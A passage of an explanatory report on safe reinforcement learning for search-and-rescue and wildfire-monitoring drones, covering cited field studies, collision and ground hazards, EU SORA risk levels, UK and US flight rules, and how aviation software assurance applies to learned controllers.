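# Safe reinforcement learning on rescue and environmental-monitoring drones: what safety assurance requires

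## Rescue and monitoring drones, and where a learned controller sits in them

Rescue and monitoring drones are small uncrewed aircraft, mostly with four or more rotors, that carry cameras and other sensors over ground that people cannot reach quickly. Police forces, mountain rescue teams, fire services and ecologists fly them to look for missing people, follow wildfires, watch accidents and survey land and wildlife. Researchers want to use reinforcement learning (RL) for part of the steering. In RL, a program learns a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, guided by a numerical reward. Safe RL is the branch that tries to limit unsafe behaviour during training, in use, or both. Safety assurance is the separate task of showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that the resulting flight is safe enough.

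### What the drones do

In a search, a drone mostly helps by reaching people before ground teams can. When two hikers got lost near Bear Mountain in Colorado, short of water and phone battery, the county sent ground teams, all-terrain vehicles, a drone and a helicopter. The drone team located them first and flew in supplies while the ground teams were on their way up, according to CBS News' *Rescue crews find hikers lost near Bear Mountain in Colorado*. CBS News' *Colorado mountain rescue team used drone to drop flashlight to stranded hiker* describes a night search on Quandary Peak, where the crew used a thermal camera to spot a 19-year-old waving his arms in the snow, then dropped him a flashlight.

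Drones could cut the time it takes to locate avalanche victims by up to half, according to some mountain rescue teams cited in the medical review *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine*. The review presents this figure only as a suggestion, and it deserves no more weight than that. There is better evidence from emergency dispatch. In *Drones providing live video to dispatch centers during time-critical incidents*, the drone took a median of 4 minutes 24 seconds from dispatch to arrival, compared with 8 minutes 50 seconds for the first ground unit. In 44 of 45 alerts, the drone arrived first or was the only resource there.

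Fire crews use piloted drones to find hotspots, and survey teams use them to map terrain and vegetation. *A Review on the State of the Art in Copter Drones* also lists this mapping as a search-and-rescue task, because knowing the ground helps a team plan its approach.

Police Scotland assigns at least two people to every drone: a pilot who flies and watches the camera feed, and an observer who keeps the aircraft in sight. Ewers, Anderson and Thomson (2025) note in *Recurrent Auto-Encoders for Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue Planning* that pilots tend to fly to a spot, stop, and only then look around, because flying and searching at once is too much. Software that did the flying would free the pilot to search. Flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the remote pilot cannot see the drone directly, would free the observer too, but the crew would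 lose the person who currently watches for helicopters.

### Reinforcement learning from zero

*Autonomous UAV Navigation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Pham, La and colleagues, 2018) describes about the smallest example that still involves a real drone. The drone flies in a closed room divided into a 5 by 5 grid. The *state* is the information the controller acts on, here the drone's cell. An *action* is one choice, here a move to a neighbouring cell. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here +100 for reaching the goal in the far corner and −1 for anything else. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and an *episode* is one attempt from start to goal.

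Their program kept a table of the estimated total reward to come for each move in each cell. After each move, it shifted that move's estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next cell. It usually took the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally took a random one to try alternatives. The first episode with the real drone took 100 steps. After 38 episodes, the drone flew the shortest route, which took 8 steps.

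Training of this sort maximises the expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r is the reward after each step, T is the number of steps in the episode, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. 𝔼 is the average over everything random, such as the wind or the missing person's location. Pham and colleagues used γ = 0.9. The eight-step route then scores 42.6 and a route with two wasted moves scores 32.6, so maximizing the score favors shorter routes.

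J is an average, so a policy can score very well on it and still crash once in ten thousand flights. A collision enters the sum only as the negative number the designer assigned to it, and enough small gains elsewhere can outweigh that number. This report later covers methods that put a separate limit on danger during training.

Current systems replace the table with a neural network, which can take in camera images and maps but needs far more training. Ewers, Anderson and Thomson (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Time-Critical Wilderness Search And Rescue Using Drones*, trained each model for at least 21 days and half a billion steps. Networks also fail while they are learning. In Chandra and Ng (2026), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response*, somewhere between 0 and 20% of simulated flights found a fire without crashing around the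 200th episode. That much training and failure is impractical with real aircraft, so developers train in simulation, then freeze the network and fly the fixed policy.

A fixed policy can still give different commands for the same camera image if it keeps a memory of earlier observations. The search policy in *PA-SaR* (2026), a system for teams of rescue robots, has such a memory and receives only what the robot has perceived so far, never the true map. Testers therefore have to cover histories of observations as well as individual situations.

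### Why developers try it here

The simple alternative is to fly a fixed pattern, such as parallel lines like those of a lawnmower. This would eventually cover the whole area, but wilderness search areas can run to tens of kilometres each way, and the battery runs out before the drone finishes. *The Emergence of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning* (2025), a survey, adds that fixed patterns ignore where people are likely to be. It also covers several drones working in one area, where each has to avoid the others while its surroundings change.

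Another reason is that the radio link between drone and controller may fail, as Kulkarni, Chaphekar and colleagues (2020) note in *UAV Aided Search and Rescue Operation Using Reinforcement Learning*. They add that rescuers often know little about the place they are searching, and argue that RL needs no prior knowledge of the environment. In their simulation, a drone moved through a building towards the signal from a victim's phone and received a reward each time the signal grew stronger.

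That argument is weaker than it looks. The drone needed 30,000 practice runs in the same building, with the victim in the same place, and a trapped person cannot wait for that. The practice can move into a simulator, but someone has to build it, and a simulator is itself a model of the environment. RL can offer a policy trained on thousands of varied cases that responds quickly to a new one. Ewers and colleagues used a new probability map in every episode to provide that variety.

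Chandra and Ng make a similar case for fires, which change faster than crews can redraw their plans. They call model predictive control impractical for applications that need real-time updates. This seems too strong, because the method is designed to repeatedly recompute the best next moves from a model, and *PA-SaR* includes both kinds of controller as alternatives in one system.

### Three places for a policy

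Where the network sits matters more for safety than which algorithm trained it.

A learned controller can do mission planning by deciding where to search. The 2024 policy from Ewers and colleagues takes a map of where the missing person might be and outputs a heading for each 8-metre step. It found 19.0% of simulated missing people, against 11.9% for an earlier search algorithm and 7.8% for a lawnmower pattern. (The paper's conclusion gives the improvement over the earlier algorithm as "160% more", but it is 60% more.) The figures are low because the flights are short. A 512-metre path with a view 5 metres wide covers about 11% of the search square.

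When such a policy fails, the drone searches the wrong place, and the walker may die because nobody finds them. The drone itself stays safe as long as something else steers it around the trees. The study assumes this obstacle avoidance, along with flat ground and perfect tracking of the route. A bad plan can also take the drone outside the permitted square. In training, a step outside reduced the reward by 1.0, which discourages leaving but does not prevent it.

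A policy can instead do guidance, choosing velocity and avoiding obstacles from moment to moment. In *FIRE-VLM*, Webb, Habibpour and colleagues (2026) trained one to track a wildfire in a detailed simulation with real terrain and fuel data. At each step, the network takes two camera images plus the drone's position and velocity, and commands the drone either to hover or to move at a fixed speed in one of six directions. A conventional controller turns the command into motor speeds. To speed up training, the team gave extra reward when a vision-language model, a network that matches pictures to text, scored the camera view as similar to a written description of a wildfire. The policy found a fire about 100 metres away and out of view in 171 seconds on average, compared with 641 seconds when trained without the extra reward. The team did not test against a simple spiral or lawnmower pattern,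 so the results don't show whether the task needed RL.

A guidance failure can crash the drone into a tree, a hillside or another aircraft. The reward had terms for movement, energy, collisions, altitude above 400 metres and resemblance to fire, but none for other aircraft or for people below. The altitude penalty is about 0.2 per step just above the limit, while the policy collected about 1.3 per step overall in the near-fire test. A policy could therefore gain reward by flying above the limit if a better view from there outweighed the penalty.

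The third place is attitude control, where the network sets the motor commands that keep the drone level. If it fails here, the aircraft tumbles. Pham and colleagues list studies going back to 2005 that applied RL to this low-level flying, for instance against complex airflow. They kept their own learning out of this layer, but the learned part still depended on the controllers beneath it. Their first, simplest position controller made the drone overshoot each cell and become unstable. A better-tuned conventional controller fixed this and held the drone within 0.3 metres.

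The time available to correct a learned controller's mistake depends heavily on what it controls. A poor search plan plays out over minutes, so a supervisor with a map can notice it. A bad velocity command at 15 m/s uses up 45 metres of clear air in three seconds. A bad motor command leaves only a fraction of a second, which is too short for a human to catch it.

### The running example

The rest of the discussion uses one imaginary flight as a recurring example. A 9 kg quadrotor, 1.5 metres across, is searching for a missing walker over a thinly populated wooded valley. It flies at up to 15 m/s, beyond its pilot's sight, and a rescue helicopter may arrive at any time, as one did at Bear Mountain. The policy handles guidance: it sends velocity commands to a conventional autopilot, which keeps the aircraft level and turns the commands into motor speeds. A working autopilot should therefore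 stop the policy from flipping the drone over, but it will not by itself stop the policy from flying the drone into the helicopter.

### What can go wrong on these missions

Crewed aircraft come first because one collision can kill several people. In UPR's *Drone incursions over the Spokane fires are the latest example of a dangerous trend* (2026), a federal drone official explains that these aircraft work over a fire from the ground up to several thousand feet. The lead planes that guide air tankers fly low over the flames at about 150 miles per hour, according to DVIDS's *Busy airspace*, a US Forest Service account. If a drone flies straight toward a lead plane at 15 m/s, the two close a one-kilometre gap in about 12 seconds.

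In January 2025 a small drone and a water-dropping aircraft collided over Los Angeles, and *Drone strikes LAPD helicopter during Calif. brush fire* (FireRescue1, 2026) reports a strike that temporarily grounded a police helicopter. Near misses are far more common. *Civilian drones ground aircraft battling Wash. wildfires* (Roebuck, 2026) reports 26 incursions in one day, four of them directly into the path of firefighting aircraft. For 2025, UPR reports 53 incursions over US wildfires and DVIDS reports 218 sightings. The two tallies evidently count different things, but both are well above the figures for earlier years.

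These counts cover people who flew without permission, so they don't give a failure rate for authorised rescue drones, with or without a learned controller. They do show why drones must stay within their agreed airspace. When someone sights an unauthorised drone, the fire manager has to stop all air operations, including medical evacuation. A search drone that left its agreed airspace could cause the same harm without a collision.

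Webb and colleagues also list hazards in the air: smoke that hides the flame edge, updrafts and turbulence from the fire, and degraded satellite navigation. Their tests included dim light and a wind of about 5 m/s, which they call high but which is a gentle breeze on the Beaufort scale. None of the five test tasks removed satellite navigation, although the policy takes the drone's position as an input. In a steep valley the terrain can block satellite signals, and a policy that receives a wrong position will steer as if it were correct.

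A drone searching for a missing person can't easily avoid flying over people, including the walker, the ground teams and the few residents. At 15 m/s the example drone has about 1,000 joules of kinetic energy. If it lost power at 60 metres, it would hit the ground three and a half seconds later with about five times that, ignoring air resistance. The drone can also disturb animals. Ewers and colleagues mention noise as a possible disruption to wilderness areas, and on a wildlife survey, scaring off the animals also makes the count less accurate.

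The last hazard comes from the reward. Chandra and Ng rewarded their simulated drones for staying near an "optimal" distance from a fire, visiting new cells and discovering new fires, and they narrowed the safety margin as training went on. The average distance to the nearest fire fell from 7.5 units to 1.0, which is two drone widths. Chandra and Ng count this as a success, and by their own measure it was, since nearly every flight after episode 400 found a fire and hit nothing. But the curves come from a single training run, and the simulation had no wind, uneven terrain, sensor noise or communication delay, so the drones learned to fly close to fires without facing the dangers of doing so.

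A search drone can be rewarded for each new area it views, in proportion to the probability that the missing walker is there. This reward draws the drone to the walker's most likely location, and a helicopter crew working from the same information will head for the same place.

### Safety, assurance, approval, certification

People use these four words loosely, and the differences matter from here on.

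*Safety* means that the risk of harm to people is acceptably low. For the valley flight, those people are mainly on the ground and in other aircraft. Losing the drone in an empty wood ends the mission in failure and costs money, but it is not in itself a safety failure. A good search record does not make a flight safe either, because helping the walker does not reduce the risk to the helicopter crew.

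*Assurance* is the work of producing justified confidence that the risk is that low, together with the resulting evidence. Chandra and Ng's near-perfect success rate is a performance result. To become assurance, it would need at least a defined set of conditions, an argument that the simulation represents them, and enough independent runs to support the claimed rate.

*Approval* is an authority's permission for a particular operator to carry out a particular kind of flight under stated conditions. *Certification* is an authority's formal finding that a product, such as an aircraft design, meets published requirements. An operator can have approval to fly a drone with an uncertified design over one valley, and certification alone does not give a drone permission to fly there. The legal category of the flight determines which of the two the example needs.

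## Which flight rules apply, and how they set the safety target

In the European Union, the same drone flying over the same valley can fall under EU rules when a university is testing it and under national law when a fire brigade is using it to search for a missing walker. The operator therefore has to determine which rules apply before working out how safe the flight must be.

### The European categories, and the flights outside them

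Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 sorts civil drone flights into three categories by risk. The open category needs no prior permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and remain in the pilot's sight. The example valley flight leaves the pilot's sight, so it doesn't qualify. The certified category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, and is regulated much like crewed aviation. The specific category covers flights between these two, including the valley flight, and the operator normally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority.

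Article 2(3) of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, excludes aircraft while they carry out military, customs, police, search and rescue, firefighting, border control, coastguard or similar work. The exclusion applies only if the work is done in the public interest, under the control and responsibility of a member state, and by or on behalf of a body with public-authority powers. Member states must still pay due regard to the law's safety objectives, and they can choose to apply the EU rules to some or all of this work.

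A fire brigade searching for the walker therefore flies under national law unless its country has opted in. A contractor searching on the brigade's behalf normally does too, because the exclusion depends on the mission, not on who owns the aircraft. The EU rules apply when the same contractor maps timber for a landowner, or when a research institute tests a search policy over the valley, because neither is carrying out a rescue. Practice exercises and volunteer teams are harder to classify, and the rules that apply to them depend on how each country organises its rescue services.

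The exclusion helps developers less than it seems to, because they will do most of their test flying before any brigade adopts the system, and those flights need ordinary authorisation. A brigade excluded from the EU rules also still has to decide how safe its flights must be, and the method in the next section is the obvious one to use.

### The target behind SORA

Operators usually get an authorisation in the specific category through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts shared drone guidance, released version 2.5 in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). Regulators and staff of drone companies such as Wing, Zipline and DJI contributed to it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then issued an EU version in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU)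 2019/947* (2025). An operator can skip SORA if a standard scenario or one of EASA's ready-made risk assessments already covers the flight. The example assumes that none does.

The target for people on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per ten million flight hours in airspace where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. EASA chose these targets so that drones pose no greater risk to people not involved in the flight than crewed aviation does.

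No drone operator can directly measure a rate of one death per million hours, so the method works back from that rate to a more frequent event, *loss of control of the operation*. This means a situation whose outcome depends heavily on luck or that no contingency procedure can handle. It includes leaving the permitted volume and an unplanned emergency termination inside it.

This definition is broad when applied to a learned controller. If the policy flies the drone into a tree in an empty wood and the pilot cannot prevent it, the crash counts as a loss of control even though nobody is hurt. It also counts when an emergency device cuts the motors because the policy misbehaved, even though the device worked as intended.

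### Drawing the flight

The operator first defines the *flight geography*, the space where the drone flies normally. The *contingency volume* around it leaves room to correct a deviation. Together they form the *operational volume*. A *ground risk buffer* surrounds the footprint of this volume, and a drone that leaves the volume should come down inside the buffer. By the simplest rule, the buffer is at least as wide as the volume is high, so a 100-metre ceiling needs a buffer at least 100 metres wide. Leaving the operational volume counts as a loss of control, whereas the search policy described earlier lost only a little reward for leaving its square.

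This step is difficult for rescue teams because they don't know in advance where they will need to fly. EASA allows a generic authorisation covering many locations if the operator has procedures for drawing the volumes and buffers correctly each time. The team then has to check the population and airspace before each search can start.

### Ground risk

The *intrinsic ground risk class* runs from 1 to 10. It depends on the drone's size and top speed and on the highest population density beneath the operational volume and buffer. At 1.5 metres across, the example drone falls in the column for aircraft up to 3 metres and 35 m/s. Top speed means the highest speed the designer allows anyone to command, so capping this particular flight at 15 m/s does not lower the class.

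Forest with about one small building per square kilometre counts as having fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, which puts it in class 3. Small farms count as having fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, which puts them in class 4. The densest part sets the class, so a valley with a few farms along the road is class 4 even if most of it is empty.

An operator can lower the class with mitigations:

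| Mitigation | Reduction in class |
|---|---|
| Buildings shelter most of the people below | 1 or 2 |
| Restrictions on place or time reduce the number of people at risk | 1 or 2 |
| The crew watches the ground and steers away from people | 1 |
| A parachute or similar device makes the impact less deadly | 1 or 2 |

Several of these fit a search badly. People in the woods have no buildings to shelter them. The missing walker cannot count as an "involved person", because EASA reserves that term for people who know about the flight and have accepted its risk. Ground teams could qualify after a briefing. The operator gets credit for watching the ground only if the crew then steers away from people, but the policy is rewarded for flying the drone towards a person.

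A parachute does not conflict with the mission in this way. It must cut the risk to people by about 90% to earn one point and 99% to earn two. A single failure must not both cause the loss of control and weaken the parachute's effect, which is a good reason to keep the parachute's trigger off the computer that runs the policy. The calculation below starts without a parachute.

### Air risk and the resulting SAIL

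The *air risk class* (ARC) describes how often a drone would encounter a crewed aircraft in the chosen airspace. The classes range from ARC-a, where encounters are so rare that the drone needs no means of avoiding traffic, to ARC-d, where they are most frequent. Uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet over rural land normally falls in ARC-b, where an encounter is unlikely but possible.

An ARC-b flight beyond the pilot's sight needs a basic ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. At this height, EASA expects the drone to avoid them mostly by descending rapidly to where crewed aircraft never fly. Over a wooded valley, that descent takes the drone towards trees, so the avoidance system needs data on where the trees are.

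The ground and air classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL). Each class sets a minimum, and the higher of the two minimums applies:

| Minimum SAIL | Ground risk class after mitigations | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or lower | ARC-a |
| II | 3 | ARC-b |
| III | 4 | none |
| IV | 5 | ARC-c |
| V | 6 | none |
| VI | 7 | ARC-d |

Operations above class 7 belong in the certified category. In the example, class 4 requires at least SAIL III and ARC-b requires at least SAIL II, so the operation is SAIL III.

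For the upper levels, EASA directly states the maximum rate of loss of control: 10⁻⁴ per flight hour at SAIL IV, 10⁻⁵ at SAIL V and 10⁻⁶ at SAIL VI. The maximum for SAIL III is 10⁻³, or one loss of control per thousand flight hours, but it is given less directly. It follows from a note on system safety that gives 10⁻⁴ as a possible share for the aircraft and its supporting systems, on the traditional assumption that technical causes make up 10% of the total. The 3,000 failure-free test hours that EASA links to SAIL III imply the same total.

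The allowance of 10⁻⁴ losses of control per flight hour matters most to a developer. It has to cover failures of the motors, battery, autopilot, radio link and satellite navigation as well as the policy, so a policy that caused one loss of control in ten thousand flight hours would use up the whole allowance by itself.

A rough calculation shows how the rate relates to the target on the ground:

$$R=\lambda\,D\,A$$

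R is deaths per flight hour, λ is the rate of loss of control, D is the number of people per square metre, and A is the *critical area*, the area where a crash would hit anyone present. The formula assumes that every loss of control ends in a crash and every hit kills. For a 3-metre aircraft, EASA takes A as 65 square metres. With λ at 10⁻³, R is about 3 deaths per million hours at 50 people per square kilometre, three times the target, and about 1 at 15 people per square kilometre. Successive classes differ by a factor of roughly ten, so they cannot match the target more closely than this. The example drone is also smaller than 3 metres, so its critical area would be smaller.

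Adding a parachute worth one point changes the result to class 3 and SAIL II. The 300 test hours that EASA links to SAIL II imply a permitted rate of 10⁻², ten times higher than without the parachute. The parachute therefore relaxes the requirements on everything that might cause a crash, including the policy. That is reasonable for people on the ground, but a parachute doesn't protect a helicopter crew from a collision. The crew's protection now depends on the ARC-b label being right and on the drone's ability to avoid traffic.

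### What the helicopter changes

The ARC-b classification may well be wrong during a search, because the ARC reflects typical traffic and the same emergency can also bring in a helicopter. EASA warns that special events can invalidate the assumed traffic density, and wants a system that alerts operators to local changes. An authority can also raise the ARC.

If the authority treats the valley as ARC-c during a search, the example becomes SAIL IV, even over completely empty ground. The permitted rate of loss of control falls to 10⁻⁴, traffic avoidance has to reach medium robustness, and EASA itself has to verify the drone's design. At ARC-d, the flight would be SAIL VI and need a type certificate, the formal approval that crewed aircraft designs get. A small search drone seems unlikely to get one.

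Most operators would therefore try to keep the two aircraft apart. The incident commander could order the drone to land before the helicopter enters the valley. The safety argument then depends on the order reaching the crew and on the crew being able to land the drone whatever the policy is commanding. Reserved airspace could justify ARC-a, but only if the helicopter also stayed out of it. Even then, the ground risk would keep the flight at SAIL III.

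The team could also post observers to watch the sky, which EASA accepts as a way of avoiding traffic in every ARC. EASA assumes an observer cannot spot an aircraft beyond about 3.7 km, and wants the warning to reach the pilot in under 15 seconds. If a helicopter at 60 m/s and the drone at 15 m/s fly straight towards each other, they cover 3.7 km in 49 seconds. If the warning takes 15 seconds to reach the pilot, 34 seconds remain, and descending 60 metres at 3 m/s takes 20. That is enough time in open country, but in a steep valley a helicopter can come round a ridge at a much shorter distance.

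If an observer always has the drone within visual range, the operator may lower the initial ARC by one class, though never to ARC-a. This would return ARC-c to ARC-b and SAIL IV to SAIL III, but it would also require the observers whom BVLOS flight was supposed to free.

### Containment

Containment protects people outside the planned area from a drone that flies away. The operator checks the average population density out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, or to 5 km if that is farther. At 15 m/s the drone would cover 2.7 km, so the 5 km minimum applies. A SAIL III drone of this size needs only low containment if the surrounding average is below 5,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of 40,000 or more gathers within a kilometre, and the valley easily meets both conditions.

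The operator can meet the low level by ensuring either that no single probable failure can take the drone out of its volume or that the drone leaves it less than once per thousand flight hours. In both cases, a person or system must begin ending the flight as soon as the drone leaves the volume.

There is a dispute about whether these requirements are too strict. In DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025), an organisation called DCRO argues that they overstate the number of fly-aways by assuming one departure per thousand flight hours and a one-in-ten chance that the termination system then fails. That may be true for autopilots with long service records, but a newly trained policy has no such record, so a cautious starting figure makes sense for it.

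The definition of a failure is a bigger worry for learned controllers. EASA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a component from functioning as intended, and adds that errors can cause failures but are not failures themselves. If the policy steers the drone out of the volume because its training never included a certain pattern of gusts, every component is still working, and the network is computing exactly what its developers froze into it. An operator could argue that no failure has occurred and that the drone passes the "no single failure" test. The numerical test is better here because it concerns how often the drone leaves the volume.

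Medium containment also requires that no single failure take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. Developers must follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could directly cause this. EASA lists an independent flight termination system as one way to meet the first requirement. The rules do not require medium containment for the example flight, but an operator using a learned controller would be wise to fit such a system anyway.

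### The safety objectives

The SAIL also sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 *operational safety objectives*, which cover the organisation, the aircraft, the crew, outside services and the weather. Each objective has a required level of *robustness*. A measure's robustness depends on how well it reduces risk and how certain that reduction is, and the weaker of the two determines the level. An excellent safety device therefore has low robustness if the only evidence for it is the operator's word.

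In general, an applicant can declare compliance at low assurance and must have supporting evidence at medium assurance. At high assurance, the authority or a body it appoints verifies compliance.

At SAIL III, one objective, operational procedures, must reach high robustness. Nine need medium robustness, including crew training, maintenance, and defining and coping with the weather the drone may meet. Six need only low robustness, including system safety, the radio link and protection against dangerous pilot inputs. The operator may leave out one objective, which is designing essential components to an airworthiness standard.

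For system safety, the designer must provide a hazard assessment and an appraisal showing that the design keeps hazards small after a probable fault. The authority may accept the designer's own statement of compliance, but at SAIL IV, EASA would check the design.

SAIL III relies more on the crew than on independent scrutiny of the drone. That balance is sensible when a trained pilot is flying, but less reassuring when a neural network chooses the velocity and the pilot may have three seconds to notice a mistake.

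The last step is to gather all the claims and evidence into a *comprehensive safety portfolio*, on which the authority bases its decision.

### The United Kingdom

In 2025 the UK Civil Aviation Authority introduced UK SORA, which is also based on SORA 2.5. According to *SAIL levels explained*, a guide by the drone retailer heliguy, the ground risk class depends, as in the EU, on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the highest population density in the footprint. The guide also says that a low SAIL does not guarantee approval, since the authority can refuse a SAIL II application with poor evidence and grant a SAIL IV application that supports every objective. British operators still have to work from the authority's own text, because an EASA design verification does not automatically satisfy a UK requirement.

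### The United States

Staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helped write SORA, but the FAA's general drone rules do not use SAILs. Most drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) fly under Part 107, which requires the pilot or an observer to keep them in sight. To fly the example BVLOS, an operator needs a waiver, which the FAA can grant if the operator shows that the flight would be safe under the waiver's conditions. Part 107 sets no target equivalent to "one loss of control per thousand hours", so the applicant has to propose both the argument and the level of proof.

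A government body can also operate a drone as a *public aircraft* under federal law when the drone performs a governmental function such as firefighting, search and rescue or law enforcement. The agency then takes responsibility for the aircraft's airworthiness and the pilot's qualifications, and the FAA controls access to the airspace through a certificate of waiver or authorisation. The statute also lists aeronautical research and biological resource management among its examples of governmental functions, so this status can cover some test flights and wildlife surveys that the EU exclusion would not. A contractor does not qualify merely because a fire department is paying, since the statute also sets rules on ownership, exclusive leasing and commercial use.

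The FAA wants to replace waivers for routine BVLOS flying with a new Part 108. Under the proposal of August 2025, operators of smaller, lower-risk fleets would apply for a permit, while larger or riskier operations would need a certificate and face closer oversight. A civic-interest category would cover work in support of public bodies, which would suit a contractor's search or wildfire drone. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet accepted industry standards instead of getting a traditional type certificate. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, describes the change as a move away from case-by-case exemptions and lists emergency support among the missions it would make easier.

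These are still proposals, and the final text may differ. The statutory deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026. The White House began reviewing the rule on 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

The proposal's right-of-way rules matter most for the valley. Under Part 107, a drone always yields to crewed aircraft. The proposal would often make the crewed aircraft yield instead, unless it broadcasts its position electronically. Other exceptions include aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. More than half of the first-round comments concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and the FAA reopened the question in January 2026.

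Under the proposed rule, a rescue helicopter that broadcasts its position would keep its right of way over drones. If its transmitter is broken and it is landing in a forest clearing rather than at a heliport, it might legally have to give way to a drone its crew cannot see. Regardless of the final rule, a search drone should yield to every crewed aircraft it can detect.

### Limits on surveillance

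Search, wildfire and wildlife drones carry cameras over places where people live, and they face limits on both the data they collect and where they fly. Data law governs what the operator may record, how long to keep it and who may see it. In the EU this is usually the General Data Protection Regulation, with separate rules for police work. SORA does not cover privacy, data protection or environmental protection, so a SAIL III authorisation does not settle any of these questions. Limits on the flight path come mainly from the authorisation and from geographical zones, which member states can use to keep drones away from sensitive sites or protected nature areas. Developers can give a learned controller such a zone as a hard boundary. Data limits are harder to handle this way, because a policy rewarded for finding people will bring the camera to anyone outdoors, including residents in their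 gardens, and deleting the footage afterwards does not undo the flight.

### Automation and learned software

None of these rules bans a learned controller as such. They mostly regulate automation by whether the pilot can intervene. EU rules define an *autonomous* flight as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, regardless of the software's complexity, so the example is not autonomous as long as the pilot can take over. Part 107 likewise allows automated flight but requires the pilot to be able to direct the drone.

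EASA's glossary describes an automatic system as one that supports the crew by executing "predefined processes". A frozen network fits this only loosely. Its calculation is fixed in advance, but nobody wrote down what it should do in each situation, so a reviewer has no list of processes to check.

The safety objectives leave further gaps. One requires automatic protection against pilot commands that would take the drone outside its flight limits, but it addresses human error and does not apply if the operator shows that no pilot is in the control loop. No equivalent objective protects the drone from a neural network's bad commands. The system safety objective requires a recognised software development method only at SAIL V and VI, and the containment rules require one only at the medium and high levels, so neither requirement applies at SAIL III with low containment.

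A few general provisions help. EASA repeatedly requires applicants who use simulation as evidence to justify that the simulated environment is valid for the purpose. At SAIL II, a designer whose drone has novel or complex features with little operating experience must explain in writing how the system works and how it limits hazards. The operator must also check regularly that the drone matches its authorised configuration. If the developer retrains the network, the operator should treat the result as a new configuration, even though the hardware is unchanged.

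None of the 17 objectives covers how much training the network needs, which conditions that training must include, or how to show that the policy behaves acceptably between tested cases. Aviation regulators are addressing these questions in separate guidance on artificial intelligence.

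## What aviation regulators ask of a learned function

Aviation regulators had an established method for checking flight software long before anyone proposed using a neural network to steer an aircraft. Their guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) keeps the parts of that method that work on neural networks and replaces the rest.

### How aviation checks ordinary software

The method comes from DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and that Europe uses as ED-12C. A small search drone rarely has to meet it, and the example flight at SAIL III does not, but the AI guidance is hard to understand without it.

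The developer starts by working out the worst thing a software error could cause. The answer sets a level from A to E, and the level sets the amount of work:

| Level | Worst effect of a software error | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, typically many deaths | 71 | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
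| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as injuries or a much heavier crew workload | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

A drone might be required to fly home if its battery drops below 25% or its radio link has been down for ten seconds. A programmer writes a few lines of code to do this, and the developer records which lines implement the requirement and which tests check them. The developer must trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement, to catch missing functions and code that does something nobody asked for. Engineers also have to show what happens when things go wrong. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and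 degraded sensor data among the cases they examine.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code those tests ran. If a line never ran, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. The fly-home rule has two conditions, so three tests are enough: one where neither is true, one where only the battery is low, and one where only the link is down. A decision with n conditions usually needs about n + 1 tests instead of all 2ⁿ combinations, which makes the method practical.

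### Where a trained network breaks it

Suppose the valley policy has 200,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and must keep the drone at least 500 metres from any helicopter. No single weight or identifiable group of weights implements that requirement, so engineers can trace it only to the network as a whole.

Coverage has the opposite problem, because it becomes far too easy to achieve. The code that runs a typical network is a short loop that multiplies, adds, replaces negative results with zero and repeats. A single camera image runs every line of that code and will almost certainly produce both positive and negative results, so the developer could reach the coverage for Level A with one image. Counting each artificial neuron as a separate decision would make coverage too hard, since 256 neurons that are each on or off have up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations, a number with 78 digits.

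Parts of the old method still apply. The severity levels make sense because a collision is equally bad whoever or whatever chose the velocity, and DO-178C fits the code around the network. For example, a developer can trace and test a requirement that the onboard computer reproduce the frozen network's output within 50 milliseconds. Passing that test shows that the drone is running the policy that came out of training, but not that the policy flies well.

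Reinforcement learning makes the missing requirements harder to replace. In *supervised learning*, a network learns from examples paired with correct answers, so a picture labelled "helicopter" serves as a small requirement for what the network should output. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, because the reward scores what happens during a flight and nobody specifies the correct velocity at each moment.

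### Declared conditions and evidence about training

For a learned function, EASA asks for evidence about the training and the conditions of use instead of the code. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft guidance, describes the declared conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Because nobody can trace a given command to a given rule, the developer can instead show that the network issued the command under conditions covered by the evidence.

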